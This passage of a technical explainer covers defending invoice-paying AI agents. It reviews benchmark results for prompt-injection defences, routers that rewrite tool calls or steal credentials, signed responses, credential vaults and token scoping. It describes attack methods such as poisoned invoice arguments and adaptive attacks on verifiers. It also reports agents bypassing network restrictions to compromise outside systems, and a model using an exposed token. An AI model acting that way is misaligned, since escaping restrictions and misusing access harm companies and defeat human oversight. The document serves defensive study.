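| None | 93.06% | 57.64% | 90.28% | 81.94% | 3.47% | 27.78% |
| Sandwiching | 72.22% | 52.08% | 91.67% | 83.33% | 20.83% | 34.72% |
| Spotlighting | 69.44% | 59.72% | 92.36% | 84.72% | 25.69% | 30.56% |
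| IPIGuard | 47.92% | 67.36% | 70.83% | 81.94% | 16.67% | 20.14% |
| AttriGuard | 73.61% | 46.53% | 86.11% | 76.39% | 14.58% | 34.03% |
| MELON | 79.17% | 43.06% | 86.81% | 79.17% | 2.78% | 25.00% |
| DRIFT | 39.58% | 37.50% | 86.11% | 79.86% | 44.44% | 36.81% |
| CaMeL, with policies | 0.69% | 2.08% | 43.75% | 39.58% | 29.17% | 26.39% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 5.56% | 82.64% | 73.61% | 27.08% | 20.83% |
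| AuthorityFlow with purification | 9.03% | 5.56% | 84.72% | 75.00% | 58.33% | 60.42% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, letting through one with Qwen3.6-27B and three with GPT-4o, but it completed fewer than half of the clean tasks. AuthorityFlow let through 13 attacks with Qwen3.6-27B and 8 with GPT-4o, and it reduced the clean-task completion rate by about eight percentage points with each model.

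A 9% success rate is high for payments, because a fraudster can try again. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 61%, compared with about 7% at CaMeL's rate of 0.69%. These figures are rough, because real failures probably cluster in particular tasks. Willison argues that even a defence that stops 99% of attacks is inadequate, because attackers look for the 1% that get through.

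#### Completing the task after a blocked attack

Blocking a poisoned payment protects the company's money, but Halden still hasn't been paid its 18,400 złoty. On its own, AuthorityFlow completed only 27.08% of tasks under attack with Qwen3.6-27B and 20.83% with GPT-4o, where the undefended agent completed more. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a follow-up step called purification, which proposes a corrected argument and puts it through the same verification. This raised completion to 58.33% with Qwen3.6-27B and 60.42% with GPT-4o without letting through a larger share of attacks.

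For the Halden payment, purification would replace the number from the invoice with the one in the supplier's record. The harness should also alert someone, because a silent correction would hide the evidence that a fraudster had broken into Halden's mailbox.

#### Which parts of AuthorityFlow matter

Wang and colleagues also removed one part of AuthorityFlow at a time and repeated the tests on Qwen3.6-27B.

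| Part removed | Clean tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.64% | 27.08% | 9.03% |
| Source authorisation | 86.81% | 21.53% | 62.50% |
| Semantic support | 84.03% | 22.92% | 28.47% |
| Authority specific to the task | 59.72% | 27.08% | 7.64% |
| Tracing through intermediate facts | 56.94% | 13.89% | 11.81% |

Most of the protection comes from checking whether the source has the authority to set the value. Adapting that authority to the task hardly affects security, but it lets the agent complete 83% of clean tasks, compared with about 60% when each source has a fixed level of trust. For example, the agent can't learn the amount on an invoice unless the harness trusts the invoice to some extent, but trusting it for everything would let a fraudster choose the account.

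The results also depend on which auxiliary model acts as the verifier. With GPT-4o, 15.28% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 75.69% of clean tasks. With Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 24.31% and 62.50%. A company that changes its verifier should repeat its security tests, even if the agent stays the same.

### Why command detection misses poisoned arguments

The altered invoice contains no command, so Spotlighting's marking it as data doesn't help much. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request masked and looks for tool calls that still occur. A false account number on an invoice wouldn't normally trigger a payment by itself, so there may be no suspicious call to find. IPIGuard controls which tools run, but the fraudulent payment uses the same tool as the genuine one. DRIFT's results fit this explanation. It is the only one of the six that explicitly limits arguments, and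 it let through the fewest attacks with both models.

Standard tests can miss this weakness. Garby and colleagues found that in about two-thirds of AgentDojo's pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the user's task would never require. An agent that plans before reading outside text will resist nearly all of those attacks without checking any tool arguments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the more general point that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave tool arguments open to poisoning.

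### Limits of the FactAuthBench results

Wang and colleagues designed both AuthorityFlow and the benchmark, so the test cases reflect their own view of the problem. They also ran the competing defences, using official implementations or default settings. A developer who adapted a defence to a particular job might get better results, especially with CaMeL, whose performance depends heavily on its rules. But Garby and colleagues independently found that CaMeL completed only 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its rules on, so CaMeL's low figure in Wang and colleagues' study is credible.

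If the 144 cases are independent, AuthorityFlow's true attack rate on this kind of test with Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, and CaMeL's from about 0.1% to 4%. CaMeL's advantage in security is probably not due to chance, but the difference between AuthorityFlow's results on the two agent models could be.

The study names three agent models but reports agent results only for Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-4o. The third, Llama-3.3-70B, appears only as a verifier. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and neither model is among the strongest available. Newer models may resist more of these attacks without any defence, but the study doesn't test this.

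It also reports no attacks designed to defeat AuthorityFlow. An attacker who knew how it worked could write an email aimed at the verifier, or try to get a false number into a field the verifier trusts. Wang and colleagues list the verifier's resistance to such manipulation as an area for improvement. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that one defence outside the model held up when attackers adapted, but the results are preliminary and cover a different system.

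### Treating the model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a May 2026 paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues in general for putting these checks outside the model. An operating system controls which files a program can open because any program might misbehave. The researchers want developers to treat an agent's model the same way, with a separate component, called a reference monitor, that compares every action with an explicit policy and blocks anything the policy forbids. The monitor would block a forbidden action whether the cause was an attacker, a copying error or the model's own aims.

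They base their argument on eleven real attacks on agents and on the history of model-based defences, which determined attackers have repeatedly overcome. They recommend three mechanisms: separating instructions from data, giving the agent only the permissions its task needs, and tracking how information flows through the system. They accept that better models reduce the number of attacks that reach these controls, but they don't want security to depend on the model alone.

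The paper also rejects using a second language model as the reference monitor, because attackers can exploit gaps in its reasoning too. That criticism applies to AuthorityFlow, which enforces its decisions outside the agent's model but relies on another model to make the judgements. CaMeL's interpreter and a recipient allowlist come closer to what the paper recommends, though their rules can still be wrong. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a formal policy matches what its users meant.

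Critics object that a capable agent will get around any such control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions during internal evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers reply that the controls were incomplete. A shared service for downloading software packages could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, so some of the agents' actions were never properly checked.

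The same gap could exist in the Halden pipeline. If the agent can run shell commands and has access to the bank's API token, it can contact the bank directly and bypass the payment tool's check. Source rules protect the company only if they apply to every route to the bank.

### The cost of strict tracking

Strict tracking can block useful work because a language model's output could depend on anything it has read. If a model has read a supplier's record and an email, a cautious system has to label its output with both sources. After a few steps, nearly every value carries every label, and the system can no longer distinguish safe values from suspicious ones. CaMeL avoids much of this problem by carrying values in a program, but many tasks still require the agent to act on what it reads.

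Garby and colleagues measured how CaMeL's rules affect task completion, using two models on 16 banking tasks, each repeated three times. CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs with one model and 70.8% with the other when its rules were off, but 37.5% with each when they were on. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few tasks. Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for TypeGuard, another strict system, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its rules and 8 with them. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more changeable tasks, the defences added to GPT-4o also sharply reduced the number of tasks completed.

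Reported losses are much smaller for some systems. AgentCap lost 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points on clean tasks in Suresh and Gao's tests. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a loss of at most three points for a system that tracks the source of each argument separately. But the version they tested can restore a call that its tracking had blocked. Their full security guarantee applies to a stricter version, which they did not test.

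A system can also allow controlled exceptions through endorsement, an explicit decision to treat one untrusted value as trusted for a stated purpose. Garby and colleagues built an agent that adds endorsements to its program before it reads any outside text. Using one model, the agent completed 75% of runs with endorsements and 62.5% without them. But endorsement also let through the two successful attacks, in which the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file.

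An authenticated source isn't enough to justify an endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that authentication establishes where something came from, but not whether it is correct. For example, a fraudster who has broken into Halden's mailbox may be able to send signed emails.

These losses come from general-purpose assistants, which handle many kinds of request. The Halden pipeline does one job, so its developer can write the recipient rule once, in ordinary code that takes every account number from the supplier's record. That blocks very little routine work, since most invoices come from suppliers the company already pays. New suppliers and changed accounts still need a person's approval. AuthorityFlow is better suited to tasks whose sources the developer can't predict, but at its measured error rates it shouldn't be the only check on a payment.

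## Values altered or stolen between the model and the tool

The harness can check only the call it receives, which may not be the call the model wrote. A router between the model and the harness can change an account number that the model copied correctly.

### How a router gets access to the call

Companies use routers because they offer many models through one address and one key, and can switch to another model when one fails. A router may also be cheaper than the provider, or the only practical option in countries where access is restricted. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at 25 popular interactive applications that could use a custom address for the model, and found that 23 accepted one or let users supply their own key.

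TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, protects a connection between two machines. When a developer gives the harness a router's address, the harness opens a TLS connection to the router. The router decrypts the request, chooses a provider and opens a second TLS connection to it. The response returns the same way. Outsiders can't read either connection, but the router can read the whole exchange in plain text. It can change an argument in the model's tool call, encrypt the response again and send it to the harness. A stricter check of the router's certificate wouldn't reveal the change, because it would only confirm that the harness had reached the router.

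A router can also change the request, for instance by replacing the account number in Halden's record before the model reads it. Or it can keep a copy of the bank's API token, which leaves no trace in the traffic.

Requests often pass through several routers in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post about router security, gives the example of a reseller who buys from an aggregator, which uses the routing service OpenRouter to reach the company that runs the model. Each router can read and change everything that passes through it, but the customer configures only the first and can't see the others.

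### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues published the first systematic study of these risks, *Your Agent Is Mine*, in April 2026. They bought access to 28 routers through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes the study's method, drawing on its full text. The researchers opened an account on each router and connected a coding agent through it. The agent worked in a sandbox on tasks that required shell commands, package installations and file changes. The sandbox executed every call the router returned, while the researchers monitored network connections, files and running processes. A second agent classified the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it changed a call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

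| Finding | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Somebody used an AWS canary credential that had passed through | 0 | 17 |
| Somebody took cryptocurrency with a planted private key | 0 | 1 |

One of the two conditional routers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other misbehaved only on Rust or Go projects, in sessions that ran commands without asking for approval. A developer who tries a router briefly and sees nothing wrong therefore has little evidence that it is safe. The study could also have missed routers like these, so its count of nine is a minimum for this sample.

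#### What the canaries show

The sandbox could detect a changed call but not a theft, because a router that copies a key still forwards the traffic unchanged. To detect theft, the researchers planted canary credentials, which look usable but exist only to reveal a leak. They sent AWS keys through the routers and watched AWS for any use of them. They also planted the private key to an Ethereum wallet holding less than $50, and somebody emptied the wallet.

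The use of a canary key shows that somebody obtained it, but not who. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the key could have leaked at any router in a chain, or through an automated scanner on a compromised machine. The source of the leak matters more to someone accusing a particular operator than to a customer, who has lost the key either way. The count of 17 is a minimum, because a thief who stores a key for later doesn't set off the canary.

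#### What the sample can't show

The researchers chose routers from the market where they were most likely to find abuse. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. The results don't measure how common abuse is among established routing services or routers that companies run internally.

The paid sample is also very small. Even if the 28 paid routers were a random sample of their market, finding one malicious router would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.1% to 18%. The results also do not show that any router has altered a payment, since the tasks involved coding. But a router that can rewrite a shell command could change a payment's recipient just as easily.

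### Leaked keys and decoy routers

Liu and colleagues also ran two studies of how an honest router can expose its customers. In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the researchers could see the traffic from more than seven Codex sessions. The provider's logs couldn't always show whether a router operator or someone else had reused the key.

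In the second study, the researchers set up decoy routers with known weaknesses or weak passwords at 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 IP addresses. Some then became part of other people's routing chains and carried real work. They handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a malicious operator could have changed a command and the agent would have run it immediately.

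These studies show how much a single weak link can expose, and that customers may have no way of knowing it is there. *The Cost of Proxies* treats them as a measure of how likely an ordinary router is to become unsafe, but they can't provide that because nobody knows how many routers could have used the leaked key or the decoys and didn't.

### What the client can check by itself

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that need no help from the provider. A policy gate refuses shell commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each call for suspicious features, without the original to compare it with. A transparency log records each request and response, along with the router's address. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the results for the first two:

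| Type of call | Policy gate | Anomaly screening |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten commands | 100% blocked | 89.0% flagged |
| Substituted packages | 100% blocked | 50.0% flagged |
| Attacks that wait for a condition | Not measured | 50.9% flagged |
| Harmless calls | 1.0% blocked | 6.7% flagged |

The gate's perfect score comes from synthetic commands. In a further test, an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time. At a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, screening would raise about 67 false alarms for an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, screening caught 43.5% of rewritten commands and almost no substituted packages. The log doesn't stop attacks, but it takes only about 1.26 kilobytes per entry, and operators can use it afterwards to identify the sessions a bad router handled.

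*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) placed a tampering router between models and four complete coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The study used 400 handmade malicious tool calls on each of three programming tasks. None of the built-in agent settings it tested blocked any of these calls. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this through an instruction to the model, so it had no effect on a call the router added after the model had finished.

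An allowlist of domains and packages blocked between 30.8% and 44.1% of the malicious calls. It probably blocked fewer than the policy gate because many of the samples wrote faulty code or edited files, which an allowlist of this kind doesn't cover. Review by a separate language model blocked between 39.1% and 64.4%. Fu and colleagues sent those reviews directly to the provider, whereas the agents' built-in reviews went through the same router, which could tamper with them too. The tests used only three tasks and constructed samples, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other work.

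A payment is easier to protect than a shell command because the company has a record of what the payment should be. In the second version of the Halden pipeline, the payment tool would reject an account number inserted by the router, and the exact-match check would catch a switch from A2 to A3. The harness can also refuse an amount above the value of the order, or a second payment for the same invoice. These checks don't stop the router from reading secrets, so the bank's API token has to stay out of the model's context, for example in a credential vault.

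### Connecting directly to the provider

The simplest remedy is to remove the router. If the harness connects directly to the model provider, a single TLS connection covers the whole route. The company using the agent still has to trust the provider, and it loses the router's lower prices and automatic switching between models.

Adding a router usually means changing only one address in the settings, so it can happen without anyone deciding to trust the router's operator. The developer should store the provider's address where the agent can't edit it and have the harness refuse any other address.

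Running a router internally removes the unknown operator, but the software can still be faulty or compromised. Fu and colleagues report that in March 2026, malicious versions of the open-source router LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, and collected credentials and wallets. A separate LiteLLM flaw, published in August, let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to a server the user chose. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, fixed versions had been available since 9 August.

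### Responses signed by the provider

A digital signature can show that a call hasn't changed since it left the provider, however many routers have handled it. The provider signs the call with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. A router without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a changed call.

Luo and colleagues built a prototype called sign-c, which works as follows:

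1. A gateway next to the model extracts the parts of the response that determine what the agent does. These are the ID, name and arguments of each tool call, in order, and the reason the model stopped writing.
2. The gateway puts these parts into a standard form and computes a hash. It does the same for the request.
3. It signs both hashes together with the session and turn numbers.
4. A small program next to the agent recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. The agent receives the call only if everything matches.

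The signed value is *b* = (*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))), where *s* is the session, *t* the turn, *q* the request, *c* the part of the response that the agent acts on, and *H* the hash function. The function κ puts the data into standard form. Without it, the client would also reject responses from honest routers, which often reorder fields or change the spacing. Including *q* exposes a router that changed Halden's record on its way to the model. The turn number prevents a router from reusing an old call.

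A router could also remove the signature, so the client must be configured in advance to treat a missing signature from that provider as a failure. The client must get the public key directly from the provider or with the signed client software, because the router could replace a key sent through it.

When Luo and colleagues replayed 411 altered coding responses, sign-c rejected all of them. It wrongly rejected none of 694 honest responses, which is consistent with an actual false-rejection rate of up to about 0.4%. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to model calls that took about 17.8 seconds. But the only changes in the honest responses were reordered fields and different spacing. Luo and colleagues didn't test responses that a router had reassembled from a stream or converted between providers' formats, both of which are common in practice.

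No major provider appears to offer signed tool calls. Liu and colleagues found none in April 2026 in the providers' interfaces or in the Model Context Protocol. Luo and colleagues reported the same gap in May, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, revised on 2 October, still describes signing as something providers have yet to introduce. Its prototype relies on a gateway the researchers ran themselves.

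A valid signature proves only where the call came from. If the model copied a fraudster's account number from an email, the provider would still sign the call. Signing also doesn't hide the API token from a router, although sign-c can encrypt the message between the client and the gateway.

### Routers inside attested hardware

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to keep using a router without trusting its operator. The proposed system, AEGIS, puts the part of the router that handles plain text inside an enclave, an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the code loaded in the enclave.

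The client uses the attestation before it sends anything:

1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code. The client's developer reviews it, builds it and stores the resulting hash.
2. At the start of a session, a small program next to the agent requests an attestation. It checks the hash, a fresh random number and the certificate of the current connection.
3. If all three are correct, the program sends the request. Otherwise it sends nothing.
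4. The enclave forwards the request to a provider on a list built into its code, and returns the response unchanged.

Software outside the enclave handles billing and chooses the account, and it never receives the text. The provider doesn't have to change anything, which is a large practical advantage over signatures.

AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, compared with 3.7 milliseconds for the same relay without an enclave. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for four megabytes, which is short compared with a model call of about a second.

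With AEGIS, the client relies on the hardware's isolation instead of trusting the operator, though researchers have broken that isolation on some platforms. The client also relies on the certificate authorities that vouch for the provider's identity, and on a proper review of the enclave's 851 lines of code. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code to test whether coding agents could do that review. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight.

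The operator can also still see the size and timing of messages, and an observer can sometimes use these to reconstruct part of a streamed response. The protection covers only one router. OpenRouter, one of the three services in the tests, is itself a router and would still receive the text.

Other gateways already use attested hardware. Xie and colleagues say that those gateways run much more code in the enclave and let the client check that code only after sending the request, which is too late to protect a secret.

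| Remedy | Prevents changed calls | Hides secrets from the router | Median added delay | Remaining trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Yes | Yes, because there is no router | None | Provider | Available |
| Signed responses (sign-c) | Yes | Only with its optional encryption | 2.97 ms | Provider, signing gateway and stored public key | Research prototype |
| Attested router (AEGIS) | Yes, as far as the next service | Yes, except size and timing | 5.7 ms, plus 12 ms per session | Provider, hardware, reviewed code and certificate authorities | Research prototype |

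For a pipeline that pays suppliers, a direct connection is the best choice wherever the company can get one. It is available now and requires the company to trust the fewest parties.

### Execute exactly what was checked

A value can still change inside the company's own software. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's Bash tool altered some of the commands it received. The harness should therefore parse the text of each call once into a structured object, with separate fields for the recipient and the amount, and then check and execute that same object.

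In the Halden pipeline, the last step might look like this:

```
call = parse(complete_response)
payment = freeze(resolve_handles(call))
check(payment)
bank.pay(payment)
```

The harness translates the handle and then freezes the object so that no later code can edit it. If `check` fails, the program stops before the payment.

If one component instead checks the text of the call and the payment tool parses that text again, the company has checked one object and executed another, and it relies on two pieces of software to interpret the text identically. The same problem arises if a later step fills in a default value or reformats the account number. Any such change should produce a new object that goes through all the checks again. Human approval should also apply to the exact values in the frozen object.

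Models often send their responses in pieces, and some agents act on a tool call before the rest has arrived. A signature over the whole response can't protect an action that the agent has already taken, so the harness should wait for the complete response and verify the signature before parsing the call.

AEGIS applies the same principle to connections. After checking the enclave, the client accepts only the certificate it verified. When Xie and colleagues switched certificates, the connection failed before the new endpoint could handle a request.

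After the payment, the harness can compare the recipient and amount in the bank's confirmation with the frozen object. But an outside company that runs the payment tool could alter the payment and falsify the confirmation, so a statement obtained directly from the bank is better evidence of where the 18,400 złoty went.

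## Keeping credentials out of the model's text

Checks that detect a changed account number don't protect the bank's API token, because a thief only has to read it. The surest protection is never to give the model the token. The harness already does something similar when it shows the model the handle A2 instead of Halden's account number, but the token should also be unreadable to any code the agent can run.

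### How one pasted token spreads

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) divide the exposure of a credential into five stages in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work at Corvic AI, and the paper tests the company's own credential vault. Suppose a payment to Halden fails, and the bookkeeper pastes the bank's API token into the chat so that the agent can try again.

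1. **Introduction.** The token enters the conversation. It could also have entered through a prompt template, a source file or a tool's settings.
2. **Propagation.** Ordinary software copies the token to other places as it stores and processes the conversation.
3. **Trigger.** Something leads the agent to reveal or misuse the token. This could be an injected instruction in an email, a malicious tool's response or a simple mistake by the model.
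4. **Execution.** The bank accepts the token and does whatever the token permits. If the token can add payees as well as make payments, so can the thief.
5. **Persistence.** The token goes on working outside the chat and the company's network until it expires or the bank revokes it.

The bookkeeper may notice the mistake and delete the chat, but that removes only one of the copies:

| Copy | How the token gets there | After the bookkeeper deletes the chat |
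|---|---|---|
| Context | The harness sends the conversation with each request | The provider and any router have already received it |
| Logs | The harness and the tools record requests and results | The entries usually stay until the company's retention period ends |
| Memory | The harness saves notes for later sessions | A saved note can bring the token into a new conversation |
| Generated code | The model writes the token into a script | The file stays, perhaps in a shared repository |
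| Error messages | A failed request returns its own details | The message may remain in a monitoring system or a support ticket |

Deleting the chat doesn't revoke the token, so the bank will still accept it from anyone who has a copy. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, in one evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, found and used a GitHub token that a different lab's agent had exposed in public.

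Keeping the token out of the conversation prevents the first two stages and most of these copies. The fourth and fifth stages need other controls, because an agent with no secret can still make a harmful request, and a token stolen elsewhere still works.

### How often tools leak credentials

A credential can also reach the model without anyone pasting it. The harness usually passes a tool's results and error messages to the model. If a developer writes a tool that returns a whole settings object, including a token, the token goes to the model provider even though none of the developer's code appears to send data out.

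In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 10,655 MCP servers. In 1,317 of them (12.4%), they found a path by which sensitive data could reach a log, an error message or a tool's output. This isn't the share of servers that leak credentials to a model, because the count also includes paths for personal details, such as email addresses, and paths to logs that never leave the machine. A path in the code also doesn't prove that anyone's secret has passed through it.

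Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent can install. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from one marketplace, kept the 3,156 that showed signs of handling credentials, and ran those in a sandbox with fake credentials. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the full sample. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 leaked credentials through carelessness.

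Leftover debugging code accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 faults in the careless skills. Developers print values to see what their code is doing, and agent software feeds printed output into the model's context. One skill for Google Workspace printed the user's access token and the refresh token used to renew it. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 behaved normally in ordinary use but exposed credentials when the researchers hid an instruction in material the skill read.

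The 3.1% is probably a minimum for that marketplace in February 2026, since the keyword filter will have missed some leaks. It is weak evidence about tools that a company writes for itself.

Many agent tools rely on long-lived secrets that can leak. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing limited tokens. It also cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files; 2,117 of those secrets were still valid. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes a spreadsheet tool published with a working key for Google's Gemini models, which let anyone run up charges on the developer's account.

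### How a credential vault works

A credential vault stores secrets and adds them to outgoing requests after those requests have left the agent's environment. For the Halden payment, it would work like this:

1. An administrator enters the bank's token on the vault's settings page, never in a chat. The administrator also records the one host that may receive the token and the part of the request it belongs in.
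2. The harness tells the model that a connector called `bank` is available. A connector is a named link to one outside service, and its name isn't secret.
3. The model writes a payment call that names the connector, the recipient A2 and the amount.
4. The harness runs its usual checks and passes the request to the vault without a token.
5. The vault checks that the request is going to the bank's host, adds the token and sends it.
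6. The bank's response comes back through a filter that removes the token, in case an error message repeats it.

Without the host check in step 5, an attacker could get the agent to use the `bank` connector with the attacker's web address, and the vault would send the token there.

The vault must also run somewhere the agent's code can't reach. Developers often put a token in an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This keeps the token out of the prompt, but an agent that can run shell commands in the same environment can print it. Under the MCP rules, servers that run on the user's own machine should take their credentials from the environment, so developers should start these servers separately from the agent's shell.

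### Corvic's test of its own vault

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on the Corvic Security Vault, each with a single connector. They wrote down the secure outcome for each of 16 probes in advance, and all 16 results matched.

In one experiment, a program in the vault's sandbox used a GitHub connector. The program held no token, but GitHub treated its request as coming from an authenticated user, so the vault must have added one. The researchers looked for the token in the environment variables and in the request the program had prepared. They also sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, and to an unrelated service that requires a key. The token didn't appear in any of these places, and the unrelated service refused the request because it carried no key.

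In the other experiment, a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics, didn't work. FRED requires the key as a parameter in the web address, but someone had configured the vault to put it in the Authorization header, a separate field of the request, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure doesn't count against the 16 probes. Nothing leaked, but the case shows that a vault can store a secret safely and still send it in the wrong part of a request.

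The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as a test of secrecy, because no request in it showed the vault successfully supplying a key. The key's absence from an echo service therefore proves less. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because its connector was shown to work.

This is a vendor's test of its own product, and a small one. The researchers list several things they didn't test:

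- **Redirects.** The approved host may answer with an instruction to try another address. If the vault follows it with the token still attached, the token goes to a host that nobody approved.
- **DNS rebinding.** An attacker's domain can point to a harmless machine during the check and to a different one when the request goes out.
- **A compromised destination.** If an attacker controls the approved host, the vault will send the token straight to them.
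- **Other routes.** These include the renewal of OAuth tokens, MCP session data and tools that operate a browser.

They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts its secrets, whether it keeps each customer's secrets separate or whether its audit log is complete. Those gaps matter because a vault holds many secrets in one place. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets stored on its platform and advised affected users to replace their credentials.

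### Limiting what a stolen token can do

A vault makes theft less likely, while restrictions on the token reduce the damage if theft happens anyway. The company has four main choices:

| Restriction | For the bank's token | What a thief with the token could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | It can create payments but not add payees or read statements | Create payments |
| Short life | It expires after an hour | Use it until then |
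| Binding to one service | Only the bank's payment service accepts it | Use it at that service |
| Binding to one client | It works only with a private key that the vault holds | Nothing, without access to the key |

These restrictions work best together, and the first two are usually the easiest to get.

#### Scope

A token's scopes define which actions it permits. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification published in July, tells clients to request only the scopes they need. If a request needs another scope, the server returns an error naming it, and the client can request a new token.

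However, the client is supposed to include its earlier scopes in the new request to avoid losing them. Over a long session, the agent can therefore end up with a much broader token than any one step requires. The Halden pipeline should keep separate connectors for reading statements and making payments, and a person should approve any request for a wider scope.

#### Lifetime

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens because they limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. A token that lasts an hour has 30 minutes left on average if it is stolen at a random moment, while an ordinary API key may work for years.

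Clients often renew a short-lived access token with a longer-lived credential called a refresh token. A thief who has the refresh token can also renew access, so the access token's short life gives little protection. The Google Workspace skill in Chen and colleagues' study printed both tokens. The MCP rules require refresh token rotation for clients that can't keep a secret of their own, such as programs installed on a user's computer. With rotation, each renewal issues a new refresh token and invalidates the old one. If the thief and the real client both use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails and can reveal the theft.

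#### Binding to a service

The service that a token is meant for is called its audience. An OAuth standard, RFC 8707, lets the client state the audience when it asks for the token:

1. The client sends its request with a `resource` parameter that contains the web address of the service.
2. The authorization server, which issues tokens, records that audience in the token or alongside it.
3. The service checks the audience and rejects any token issued for somewhere else.

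MCP clients must send this parameter, and MCP servers must make the check. But this only works if the authorization server supports the feature, and MCP doesn't require every server to use authorization. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, writes that many implementations still omit both the parameter and the check, though the parameter has been mandatory since June 2025. Developers should therefore test that a server refuses a token meant for another service.

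#### Binding to a client

MCP's access tokens are bearer tokens, so an audience check doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen one at the service it was issued for. Binding the token to a client prevents this. In DPoP, an optional extension to OAuth, the client signs each request with a private key, and the service accepts the token only with a matching signature. Someone who copies the token from a log or a chat then can't use it without the key.

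*Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping such a key in hardware, so that software can use the key but not copy it. This prevents a thief from using the token on another machine, but malicious code on the company's own machine could still use the hardware to sign a request. The company also can't add client binding unless the bank supports it.

### Why a service shouldn't pass a token on

Suppose the company starts using an outside invoice service that sends payments to the bank. The quickest way to connect the two is to give the service the bookkeeper's bank token, which it forwards with each payment. This is called token pass-through, and it causes several problems.

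The invoice service can use the token to do anything the bookkeeper is allowed to do at the bank. The bank's logs show the bookkeeper's identity, so an investigator may not be able to tell which requests came from the service. If the service limits the number or type of payments, anyone with the token can bypass those limits by sending requests directly to the bank.

If a service forwards tokens without checking their audience, a thief can also present a token stolen from somewhere else, and the service will forward the thief's requests to the bank. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that one compromised service can in this way give access to others that accept the same token.

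The July 2026 specification forbids the practice. MCP servers must accept only tokens issued for their own use and "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". In the correct arrangement, the harness gets one token for the invoice service, which checks that the token was issued for it. The invoice service then gets a second token from the bank's authorization server, limited to the payments it needs to make. The bank won't accept the first token if it leaks, and the company can cut off the invoice service without changing the bookkeeper's access.

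### Misusing access without stealing the secret

An agent can't reveal a token that a vault keeps hidden from it, but it can still use the token. If a fraudster persuades the agent by email to request a payment to them, the vault will add the token as usual. The host check will pass because the request is going to the real bank.

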